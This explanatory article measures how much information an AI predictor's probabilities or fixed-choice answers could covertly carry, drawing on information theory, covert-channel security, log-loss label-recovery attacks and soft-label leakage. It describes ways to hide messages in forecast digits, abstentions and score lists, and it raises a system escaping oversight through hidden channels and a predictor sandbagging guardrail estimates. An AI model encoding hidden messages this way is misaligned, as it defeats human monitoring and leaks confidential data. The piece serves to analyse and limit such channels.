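# How many bits can an AI predictor send through probabilities and fixed-choice answers?

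## What is a hidden message in a probability, and why would it matter?

A hidden message in a probability is information encoded in a numerical forecast that isn't part of the forecast itself and that only a reader with the right key can extract. The idea comes from information theory and computer security. It matters for AI because some researchers hope to make powerful AI systems safer by letting them output only a probability or a choice from a fixed list, instead of free text. Such a system is a predictor. A single number leaves much less room than a page of prose for manipulating people or passing secrets, and information theory can be used to measure how much room remains.

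Suppose a hospital asks a predictor how likely a patient is to return within a month of discharge. The honest answer is the predictor's best estimate, 0.70, but the predictor returns 0.703. No doctor would treat the patient differently because of the extra 0.003. Suppose, however, that someone has a code table in which a final 3 means the patient's file mentions a certain drug. That person has now learned something the hospital never agreed to release. The sender is the process inside the predictor that picked the 3, and the reader is the person or program that decodes it with the table.

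The doctor learns from 0.703 that a return is more likely than not, which is the answer's open content. The digits can also reveal information by accident. Suppose the predictor learned from past patients' records and would have returned 0.698 if one particular record had been missing. Anyone who can compare the two numbers can infer that the record was in the training data. With the code table, a sender chose the digit to convey a message to the reader. Both cases are leakage, which is information that an output reveals beyond what its designers meant it to reveal, whether or not anyone intended it. Steganography is the deliberate kind, in which someone hides a message inside an output that looks ordinary.

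### Measuring the room in bits

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) measures information by how many messages the sender could have chosen from, regardless of what they mean. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one item from eight equally likely ones takes three such choices, so it carries 3 bits. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely options. A decimal digit has ten possible values, so it can hold about 3.32 bits. If the sender can set the last digit of 0.703 freely, that digit can convey one of ten prearranged messages. This is not enough to identify any letter of the alphabet, which takes about 4.7 bits.

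Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a random output, taking into account that some outputs are usually more likely than others. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible output and the sum runs over all of them. If a predictor picks answers A, B, C and D with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally common. Shannon gives a code that uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per answer, writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. When only one output is possible, the entropy is zero. For example, a machine that prints the digits of π needs no channel, because a second machine at the other end could compute the same digits.

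The entropy of a predictor's answers is an upper limit on how much they can leak, but the actual leakage may be far lower, because the answers vary mostly for the legitimate reason that the questions do. Mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, is a more precise measure. It equals the reader's uncertainty about the message before seeing the answer minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with zeros and ones equally common and one symbol in a hundred arriving wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If half the symbols arrived wrong, the line would transmit no information, even though the recipient would still have half of them right.

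The same calculation applies if a sender uses an odd last digit for 1 and an even one for 0, and one signal in a hundred is garbled. Each answer then conveys 0.919 bits. An output filter might garble the signals. This filter is trusted code outside the predictor that rounds answers, adds noise and limits how many the predictor can give. Rounding to one of a fixed set of values is called quantisation, and it would turn 0.703 back into 0.70. For answers chosen from a list, the filter can use randomised response, which replaces the true choice with a random one at a known rate.

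Channel capacity is the largest number of bits per answer that a sender can get across reliably using the best possible code. Shannon proved that some code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below capacity, but that no code can do this above it. Noise therefore slows a hidden message but doesn't necessarily stop it, because the sender can spread the message redundantly over many answers. A real sender might still fall well short of capacity, because the proof shows that good codes exist but not how to construct them, and approaching capacity generally requires long sequences of answers.

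### Covert channels and honest forecasts

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file or, less obviously, encode it in the amount of the bill, which the owner has to receive. Restricting the form of bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The program could also vary its load on the machine, which another program could detect from the system's performance. This signal is noisy, but a suitable encoding can get data through however small the effect on performance is, as long as it is not zero.

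Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for routes like the system load, which nobody intended for transferring information. He called the bill a "legitimate" channel, which the program could misuse. The last digit of 0.703 resembles the bill, while the time a predictor takes to answer is closer to the system load. Later writers classified channels differently. In the broad sense that suits predictors, a covert channel is any route for information that the designers did not intend as a means of communication. The third decimal qualifies because they meant it for precision. One of Lampson's remedies was to let the customer determine the bill. An easier alternative was to tolerate some leakage and limit the channel's capacity, as a narrow output does for an AI system.

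Whether anyone would notice a doctored digit depends on how people check forecasts. One check is calibration, which means that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, seven in ten patients given a 0.70 should return. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a service that announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but of little use.

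Evaluators therefore also grade forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which the true probability earns the best expected score. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 0.70, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 0.80 has 0.22. So when the honest answer matches the true probability, a sender who reports a different number gets a worse expected score.

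### The Scientist AI

AI safety researchers have long discussed "oracles", systems that only answer questions. A low-bandwidth version may only pick answers from a short list. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, has proposed a detailed recent design in this line, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (ways of acting on the world). Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, aims to eliminate the goals, and limits the affordances to returning probabilities. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data. Its inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X.

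That probability is an estimate of a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts from a prior, which gives each theory an initial weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. It then reweights each theory by how well the theory accounts for the data, which gives the posterior. The forecast is the average of all the theories' predictions under the new weights. If one theory has three quarters of the weight and gives an event a 0.9 chance, and the only other theory has one quarter and gives it 0.1, the forecast is 0.70. Real questions involve far too many theories for an exact sum, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

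*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in more formal detail. Software first turns most source texts into records that somebody claimed something, so that the predictor treats the claim as a hypothesis and does not learn to repeat it. The trained predictor then answers each query with a number between 0 and 1, written in binary to a fixed precision of B bits. The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the predictor, controls what is released.

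Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail, which is itself a Scientist AI predictor, estimates the odds of a harm the designers have specified, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If release would multiply those odds by a set factor or more, the scaffold withholds the number and outputs "noprediction", a symbol the predictor itself never produces. The user therefore receives either a number of fixed precision or "noprediction".

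These precautions guard against the possibility that a trained network pursues aims nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues call this implicit agency and trace it to two current training methods. A network that learns to imitate human text may also learn to imitate human drives, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs for their effects on the people who rate them. The Scientist AI's training would exclude any signal that depends on the consequences of its answers. According to a formal argument that rests on further assumptions, dangerous predictors should then be rare. Bengio and colleagues still worry about "a malicious process hiding in the weights" that offers plausible explanations while underestimating harm on many guardrail questions.

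That worry is about wrong answers to questions that matter. A coded 0.703 differs because the answer is very nearly right, and any damage comes through whoever reads the code. The two cases overlap in one of the harms that Bengio and colleagues give as examples, in which a system escapes human oversight by setting up lasting communication channels outside the infrastructure that people audit.

### What a covert message needs

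A hidden message can pass through a predictor only if the predictor can choose among answers, a reader can decode the choice, and some process selects answers for what they convey.

The machine printing π has no freedom to choose its output. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents the same lack of freedom as a central safeguard of the Scientist AI design, in which every well-posed question has a single correct probability, fixed by the prior and the data. The paper concedes that a trained network only approximates the correct value, so in practice its answer has some room to vary around that value. Some questions also have no unique answer. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the question assumes something impossible, the ratio becomes zero divided by zero, which any number satisfies. A self-fulfilling forecast can also lack a unique answer, because several different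 predictions might each come true if published. A commenter on an online summary of the paper objected that several world models might fit the data equally well, each giving its own consistent set of answers, and that people might be unable to tell whether the AI was choosing between them.

A message differs from noise because some process selected it. If the third decimal of a probability is only a residue of imperfect training, a reader with a code table will decode gibberish. Selection doesn't require anything like a conscious intention. It could come from a goal that emerged during training, a pattern that someone planted by tampering with the data or the weights, or a training objective that looks harmless. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI trained to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable, which would give it a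 reason to influence events.

The design also limits what a sender could know. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, much as Lampson required of a confined program, and it gives identical queries the same answer. Anything it sends has to come from the current query or from what training stored in the weights. But a query can contain confidential facts, like those in the patient's file.

In the simplest case, the reader of a hidden message is a person, such as an engineer who planted the code or an outsider who obtained it. The reader can also be a program that acts on the number, which needs no code table. If the hospital's software reserves a bed whenever the forecast reaches 0.70, then changing the forecast from 0.699 to 0.701 makes it reserve one, so the threshold serves as the decoder. Another AI model might be the reader too. Bengio and colleagues allow a scaffold to call an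 untrusted, goal-directed model alongside the guardrail, and such a model could look for patterns in any probabilities it sees.

The last candidate is a later copy of the predictor. The design keeps the consequences of released answers out of the current training run, but people may record those consequences and add them to a larger dataset for a later run. A forecast published this year could so leave traces in the training data of next year's predictor. Within a single deployment, users can give the predictor a memory it otherwise lacks by pasting old answers into new queries. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes feeding outputs and new observations back into the next query as a way to turn the Scientist AI into an agent, and advises against it when the aim is to keep the system non-agentic.

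## How many bits can a single answer hold?

If a predictor can return M distinguishable values and they arrive without errors, a single answer can carry at most log₂ M bits. The reader's code table can assign only one message to each value, because the reader could not tell apart two messages that shared a value. The table can therefore list at most M messages, and picking one of M equally likely messages takes log₂ M bits.

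The same limit holds when some messages are more likely than others, because an answer can't carry more bits than its entropy, which is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each answer. Because the logarithm curves downwards, this average is never more than the logarithm of the average of 1/p. The average of 1/p is the sum of p × 1/p over all M answers, which is M. The entropy is therefore at most log₂ M, and equals log₂ M only when all the answers are equally likely.

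Shannon gave the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each of which can carry up to 5 bits. A predictor's answer has the same kind of limit, and the forecast itself counts toward it. A yes/no answer can hold only 1 bit, so a predictor that has to use that bit for the honest answer can't also send a hidden message in it.

| Answer format | Distinguishable values (M) | Ceiling (log₂ M) |
|---|---|---|
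| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or abstain | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One of four options | 4 | 2 bits |
| Whole percentage | 0 to 100, so 101 | 6.66 bits |
| Probability to three decimals | 0.000 to 1.000, so 1,001 | 9.97 bits |
| 16-bit float from 0 to 1 | 15 × 2¹⁰ + 1 = 15,361 | 13.9 bits |
| Whole percentages for four options, summing to 100 | 176,851 | 17.4 bits |
| 32-bit float from 0 to 1 | 127 × 2²³ + 1 = 1,065,353,217 | 30.0 bits |
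| 64-bit float from 0 to 1 | 1,023 × 2⁵² + 1, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 62.0 bits |

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, or floats. These work like scientific notation in base 2, with some bits for the exponent and the rest for the significant digits. Exploring Binary's *The Spacing of Binary Floating-Point Numbers* explains that there are the same number of floats between each power of two and the next, 2^(p−1), where p is the number of significant binary digits. In the 32-bit format, p is 24, so there are about 8.4 million floats between 0.5 and 1, as many again between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on.

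Lemire (2017), in *How many floating-point numbers are in the interval [0,1]?*, counted 126 of these intervals. With 0 and 1 themselves, that makes 1,056,964,610 values, about a quarter of all 32-bit patterns. This count leaves out the smallest positive floats, which computers store slightly differently. The web page *floating points between zero and one* includes them and gives 1,065,353,216 values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Either count puts the ceiling at about 30 bits.

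Most of these values would make strange forecasts. Only one in 127 lies between 0.5 and 1, and about half are smaller than 10⁻¹⁹, so a sender who wanted the full 30 bits would have to give such tiny probabilities to ordinary events. But a sender can still convey many bits using only plausible numbers. About 168,000 32-bit floats lie between 0.695 and 0.705, the range that rounds to the hospital's 0.70, which is enough for 17.4 bits. In the 64-bit format, the same range can hold 46.4 bits.

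The count must match what the system can emit and what the reader can see. Lemire notes that software for generating random 32-bit fractions often produces only 2²⁴ different values, which would lower the ceiling to 24 bits. Language models may use even fewer values in practice. The count can also exceed the number of distinct probabilities. If the predictor writes its forecast as text with one, two or three decimals, then "0.7", "0.70" and "0.700" are the same probability but three different signals. If software passes on a raw 32-bit pattern without checking that it is a number from 0 to 1, the ceiling is 32 bits.

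### Abstentions and lists of probabilities

Abstaining counts as a symbol because a reader who receives no answer can tell that the system withheld one. If each answer can be yes, no or abstain, three answers have 27 possible combinations, enough to encode any letter of the alphabet. Using only yes and no would take five answers. *Silence-Based Communication* studies a model in which several parties compute a function of their data and use silence to convey information.

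The extra symbol adds little capacity to a richer format. Allowing abstention alongside whole percentages raises the number of possible answers from 101 to 102 and the ceiling by 0.014 bits. The Scientist AI design adds the symbol "noprediction" to the 2^B numbers that B binary digits allow. The guardrail that triggers this symbol is itself a predictor, so a sender inside the guardrail could influence when it appears. A system that chooses among several refusal messages has one extra symbol for each message.

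An abstention can reveal far more if other parts of the answer remain visible. In *TUPLE-Bench*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that return a choice from a list together with a score for each option. Their invented cases included a parcel service whose dispatcher was allowed to know that a parcel was late, but not why. In one test, the options were sixteen specific causes and "withhold", and the models were instructed to withhold if the recipient wasn't permitted to know the cause. One model, Sage, chose "withhold" in 98.96% of cases. In 98.25% of those, the true cause had the highest score among the other options. The scores therefore gave the recipient nearly all of the 4 bits needed to pick one cause from sixteen, even though Sage had chosen to withhold it.

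A list of probabilities can carry many more bits than a choice because it has many more possible values. Suppose a predictor gives a whole percentage to each of four options, and the four must sum to 100. Each possible answer corresponds to a row of 100 dots with three dividers splitting them into four groups. The dots and dividers fill 103 positions, and the dividers can occupy any three, so there are 103 × 102 × 101 / 6 = 176,851 possible answers. That allows 17.4 bits, compared with 2 bits for naming one of the four options. With ten options, the maximum is about 42 bits, compared with 3.3 for a choice. If the four-option predictor also reported a separately selected option and a confidence level in whole percentages, the total could reach 26.1 bits.

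In a second test, Yang and colleagues measured how much information leaks by accident. They removed the secret causes from the list and let the models choose only among four broad categories that the recipient was allowed to know. An attacker who knew the correct category then had to guess which of two causes lay behind it. The attacker was right in 51% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, when using the selected category alone, and in 63% to 75% when using the full output.

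At the top of those ranges, the category revealed at least 0.02 bits of a one-bit secret and the full output at least 0.19. Both are far below the ceiling, as expected when nobody is trying to send anything. The cases are synthetic, and the attacker starts with only two candidates, so the percentages don't show how often real services leak. Dropping the scores would have a drawback, because they improved later decisions in all 27 comparisons that Yang and colleagues made.

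### One number can disclose a whole list

These ceilings exist only because computers store numbers to a limited precision. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that a general real number takes infinitely many digits to write down, so any practical code has to truncate it.

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows that a single number with unlimited digits could hold an entire dataset. Boué writes each value as 8 binary digits and strings them all together after the number's binary point. Multiplying that number by 2⁸ and dropping the whole part shifts the second value to the front, and repeating the step brings up the third. Boué also gives a smooth formula with one adjustable number that can reproduce drawings of animals or a recording of the words "Hello world". The encoding doesn't compress the data, so a thousand 8-bit values need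 a number with about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal digits.

An ordinary evaluation score can hold a list in much the same way, although nobody designed it to. Many machine learning competitions use log-loss, a proper scoring rule that averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities a contestant gave to the true outcomes. The organiser keeps the true labels secret and returns only the average.

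*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows how a contestant can recover the labels from that average. Its example has five secret labels, each 0 or 1. The contestant assigns a prime number p to each label and submits p/(p+1) as the probability that the label is 1, which leaves 1/(p+1) for 0.

| Prime | Submitted probability of a 1 | True label | Probability given to the true label |
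|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 11 | 11/12 | 1 | 11/12 |

Averaging the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities in the last column. The denominators are the same whatever the labels, and their product is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. A prime appears in the numerator only if its label is 1. Here the product of the probabilities is 165/6,912, so the organiser returns a score of −(1/5) ln(165/6,912), or about 0.747.

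The contestant reverses the calculation. Multiplying 6,912 by e^(−5 × 0.747) gives 165, to the nearest whole number. The only way to write 165 as a product of primes is 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth labels must be 1 and the others 0. The contestant has learned all five labels from one score, without looking at the data or training a model. Three decimals are enough because the closest two scores among the 32 possible combinations of labels are 0.0093 apart.

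The attack began in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Contestants had to sort 512 cervical scans into three classes, and up to five times a day the site returned the log-loss over all 512. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, describes entering the contest and using these scores to recover labels. In each query, Whitehill submitted specially chosen probabilities for a small batch of scans, equal probabilities for the other unsolved scans, and near certainty for those already solved. Whitehill then subtracted the known contributions of the scans outside the batch to get the batch's score, and used a computer search to find the combination of labels that matched it.

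Most queries covered four or six scans. Six labels with three possible values each have 729 combinations, so one score disclosed up to 9.5 bits. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had recovered all 512 labels and reached a perfect score of 0.00000, placing fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard without training a classifier. When the organisers ranked entries on a larger set that included new scans, Whitehill fell to 225th.

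### What limited precision does to the attack

Each extra three-way label triples the number of combinations, and all their scores must fit into the same range. That range is finite because such competitions don't accept probabilities below a minimum, such as 10⁻¹⁵. With six labels per query, the closest two scores in Whitehill's scheme were 0.0015 apart. With seven, Whitehill found no probabilities that kept them even 0.0001 apart. The number of decimals in the returned score matters too. In a simulation with four labels per query, where the score covered only a hidden part of the test set, Whitehill recovered 93.6% of the labels from scores with five decimals. Three decimals gave 59.4%, and one decimal gave 38.8%, not much better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

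*On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for batches, in theory. One version replaces the primes with 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before. The score then equals a constant minus a multiple of a whole number whose binary digits are the labels, much as in Boué's construction. However, by the seventh label the submitted probability is so close to 1 that a 64-bit float rounds it to exactly 1, and the method fails.

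A contestant with limited precision therefore has to go back to asking several times. For N labels and numbers stored in φ bits, Aggarwal and colleagues give the number of queries for their prime method as

Θ(1 + Nφ2^(−φ/4)),

where Θ means that the formula is right up to a constant factor. As the primes grow, the submitted probabilities p/(p+1) crowd together just below 1. The proof allows for neighbours as little as 1/(4p²) apart, which the number format can separate only for primes up to about 2^(φ/4). There are roughly 2^(φ/4)/φ primes of that size, so each query can cover about that many labels.

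This bound is too optimistic because it is based on the precision of the submitted probabilities and ignores that of the returned score. Without its constant factor, the formula gives about 11 queries for 10,000 labels in 64-bit arithmetic. But a 64-bit score has at most 2⁶⁴ values, so it can determine at most 64 yes/no labels. Recovering 10,000 labels therefore takes at least 157 queries, whatever probabilities the contestant submits.

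The experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues fall well short of even that limit. In 64-bit arithmetic, a single query recovered every label in lists of up to 10 labels and failed completely on lists of more than 47. One likely reason is that the product of the first 14 primes exceeds 2⁵³, the point above which 64-bit floats begin to skip whole numbers. With one query for every five labels, the attack recovered every label in lists of up to 10,000 and in a real set of 25,000 film reviews. The team did not try to minimise the number of queries, so their 5 bits per score is not an upper limit.

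*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends the attack from log-loss to many other scores, including squared error, which is the Brier score averaged over the list. For five labels, its recipe gives submitted probabilities from 0.431 down to 0.260, which nobody would find suspicious. The paper also shows that a contestant can build the chosen probabilities into the last layers of a neural network, so that the entry looks like a genuine model.

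The attack can also work when the score contains errors. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the contestant can always recover the labels if the scores for any two combinations of labels differ by at least twice the largest possible error. With log-loss, more extreme probabilities widen these gaps but require more digits. With squared error, however, all 2^N possible scores lie between 0 and 1, so they have to get closer together as the list grows.

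### Who does the encoding

In all these attacks the organiser's server is honest. It applies a fixed formula and returns the correct result, but the questioner has arranged the question so that this result reveals the secret. The same can happen with an honest predictor. Suppose a patient's file contains five yes/no facts, and a questioner may ask only for probabilities. The questioner describes an urn with balls numbered 0 to 31 and asks how likely a randomly drawn ball is to have a number below the one that the five facts spell in binary. If the facts are yes, no, yes, yes and no, that number is 10110, or 22, and the honest answer is 22/32 = 0.6875. The questioner can work out all five facts from this answer, even though no process in the predictor chose it for what it would convey.

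To send a covert message like the coded 0.703, a sender inside the predictor encodes it in the answer to an ordinary question. The log₂ M ceiling still applies, but the sender has less freedom than a cheating contestant, who can submit any probabilities because nobody has to believe them. The sender can't choose the question, and its answer has to stay close enough to the honest one to pass as a forecast.

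## How much information do real models' probabilities carry?

The ceiling of log₂ M bits depends only on the answer format, but how much information the answers carry in practice also depends on the model. Two measures of this are the entropy of the answers and the mutual information between the answers and the outcomes they forecast. For a yes/no event, the mutual information is at most 1 bit, because the outcome's entropy is at most 1 bit.

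Suppose the hospital's calibrated predictor gives half the patients a 0.9 chance of returning and the other half a 0.1 chance. It reports three decimals, so the ceiling is 9.97 bits, but the entropy of its answers is only 1 bit. Half of all patients return, so a doctor has 1 bit of uncertainty about a patient's outcome before seeing the answer. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain, so the answer carries 0.53 bits about the outcome.

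Now suppose the predictor spreads its 0.9s evenly over the eight values from 0.896 to 0.903, and its 0.1s over eight values around 0.1. The entropy of its answers rises to 4 bits. If the choice among neighbouring values is unrelated to which patients return, the information about the outcome stays at 0.53 bits. The 3 extra bits might come from noise, other details in the patients' files or a sender.

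### Stated confidence

Researchers have mostly measured the information in models' probabilities by having language models answer a question and then state how confident they are. These probabilities have the same format as a forecast, but they refer to whether the model's own answer is correct rather than to an event in the outside world. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, put about 3,100 exam questions, school maths problems and questions about common misconceptions to six models. Each model had to give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

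| Model | Most common value | Share of top three values | Distinct values used, out of 101 | Published entropy (bits) | Most it could reveal about correctness (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
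| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The last column follows from each model's accuracy. For example, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time, and an event with that probability has an entropy of 0.70 bits.

The published entropies look too low for the answer shares reported beside them. Gemini's answers can be sorted into three groups: 100 (68.4%), the next two most common values (23.7%) and everything else (7.9%). The groups alone have an entropy of 1.16 bits, and distinguishing the values within each group can only add to that. The shares and the numbers of distinct values together imply entropies between 1.4 and 3.0 bits. Dai and Wang averaged their figures over three sets of questions, which may explain part of the gap. By both the published and the implied entropies, the models used less than half of the 6.66 bits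 that whole percentages allow.

Dai and Wang found that every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the 100-point scale, even though the coarser scale lowers the maximum information per answer to 4.39 bits. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the weakest separation.

Stated confidence can fall far short of the limits in the last column. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task in its title. Claude Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of 0.119 with being right, which corresponds to roughly 0.01 bits if the relationship is linear. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 across models, so a confidence score was a much better guide to which model had produced it than to whether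 the answer was correct.

### The probabilities behind the stated number

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next one. Software that reads these probabilities can get a much finer number than the one the model writes.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared the two in Qwen3-32B. Suppose the model writes "95". It gave the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and 20% of being 8, and the second a 70% chance of being 5 and 30% of being 0. The digits average 8.8 and 3.5, so the refined confidence is 10 × 8.8 + 3.5 = 91.5.

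On four classification tasks, the stated confidence took at most 12 different values, while the refined version took between 630 and 2,227, depending on the task. A choice among 12 values can carry at most 3.6 bits. The limit is 9.3 bits for 630 values and 11.1 bits for 2,227.

Some of the added detail was useful. On one task, keeping accepted answers at least 98% accurate meant discarding 39.7% of all answers when going by stated confidence, but only 28.1% when going by the refined number. However, whether an answer is correct is at most 1 bit of information, so most of the added capacity can't be used to convey correctness. A scaffold that passes on the underlying probabilities can therefore transmit much more information than one that passes on the written number, even when both print a percentage.

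### Habits are not limits

The low entropy of stated confidence doesn't reduce what a sender could transmit, because channel capacity depends on the best possible code, not on a model's usual answers. If the output filter accepts any whole percentage, a sender can use all 101 values equally often and reach 6.66 bits per answer, even if the model would normally answer 95 half the time. The format allows a sudden run of 37s and 62s, though it might look odd to anyone who knows the model's usual answers.

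Ordinary training can also change these habits. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, began with two models whose confidence clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. They asked each training question several times and measured how often the model gave its most common answer. They converted this frequency into a calibrated confidence and trained the model to state it.

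After this training, GPT-4.1-mini used a wider range of confidence values, and they tracked correctness better. On school maths problems, the chance that a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53% to 76%. Steyvers and colleagues had also added a little noise to the training targets to stop the model from memorising a few fixed values. Any digits that come from this noise raise the entropy of the confidence values without adding information about correctness.

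### Probabilities that reveal memorised data

Information can also leak when no process selects answers for what they convey. The clearest measurements come from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student often trains on soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for every possible class, rather than on the correct class alone.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether soft labels reveal facts about examples that the student never sees. They scattered points on a plane and labelled each one at random. The labels had no pattern, so a network could learn them only by memorising them, and a teacher memorised them all. Students then trained on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points and were tested on the other 40%.

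With three classes, students trained on the plain labels got about 30% of the test points right, no better than guessing. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for the same points got about 50%. With twenty classes, the figures were about 6% and 66%.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts such accuracies into a minimum amount of information. The soft labels revealed at least 0.08 bits about each unseen label in the three-class test, and at least 1.95 of the 4.32 bits needed to identify one of twenty classes in the twenty-class test.

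The leak arises because the teacher's probabilities at one point depend on where the boundaries between its classes run, and the unseen points helped to shape those boundaries. Behrens and Zdeborová also studied a simpler teacher that shows this exactly. It has two classes, so its whole output is a single probability p, as with a predictor. For an input with d features x₁ to x_d, the teacher computes

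ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where w₁ to w_d are its weights. Every probability it returns gives the student one linear equation in the d unknown weights. Once the student has d independent equations, it can solve for all the weights and reproduce every answer the teacher would give, including the memorised ones.

In an experiment with 1,600 weights, the teacher had memorised about 2,000 random yes/no labels. A student that saw the teacher's output for 80% of the examples got at least 99% of the rest right. About 1,600 answers therefore revealed about 400 other labels, or roughly a quarter of a bit per answer. The student had the left-hand side of each equation at the full precision the computer stored. Rounding the probabilities would have introduced an error into every equation.

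### Why temperature matters

How much a student learns from soft labels depends on their temperature. A network first gives each class a raw score z, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of class k is

exp(z_k/τ) / Σ exp(z_j/τ),

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all the classes. If the logits are 10, 4 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00 to two decimals. A temperature of 10 gives 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21, and a temperature of 10,000 gives 0.33 for each.

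Anyone with exact probabilities can recover the differences between the logits at any known temperature, so raising the temperature adds no information. A moderate temperature makes those differences show up clearly enough in the probabilities to survive rounding and influence a student model's training. At a very low temperature, the probabilities show only which class ranks first, while at a very high one the differences appear only in the late decimals.

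Behrens and Zdeborová saw this in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. Each teacher trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The researchers stopped training some teachers once these had memorised their sums but before they had found the general rule. At a temperature of 10, students given enough soft labels correctly answered even the sums they hadn't trained on, if the teacher had memorised them. They did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen, so they had picked up its memorised examples rather than the rule for adding. At a temperature of 0.1, a student's performance no longer depended on which teacher had produced the labels.

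The effect also appeared in GPT-2, an early language model, which memorised 6,000 random number sequences, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Student models trained on soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining sequences correctly, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

The small probabilities matter a lot. In one test with 100 classes, setting just the smallest probability in each soft label to zero badly hurt students that would otherwise have recovered the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that returning only the few largest probabilities would prevent much of this leakage. They used synthetic data and mostly small networks, so their percentages don't predict how much a commercial model would reveal. But a hospital that publishes exact probabilities for some patients may reveal what its predictor memorised about others.

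### Learning from outputs that have nothing to do with the task

In these experiments, the soft labels concerned the same task as the test. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, shows that a model can also pick up a trait from training data unrelated to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. In the best-known example, a language model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. Another copy of the model then trains on those numbers and names the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

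Cloud and colleagues isolated the effect in a smaller experiment with handwritten digits. They built a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and 50 auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained one copy, the teacher, to recognise digits using only the first ten outputs. Another copy of the same untrained network, the student, was trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The student could then recognise digits with high accuracy, although its training included no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

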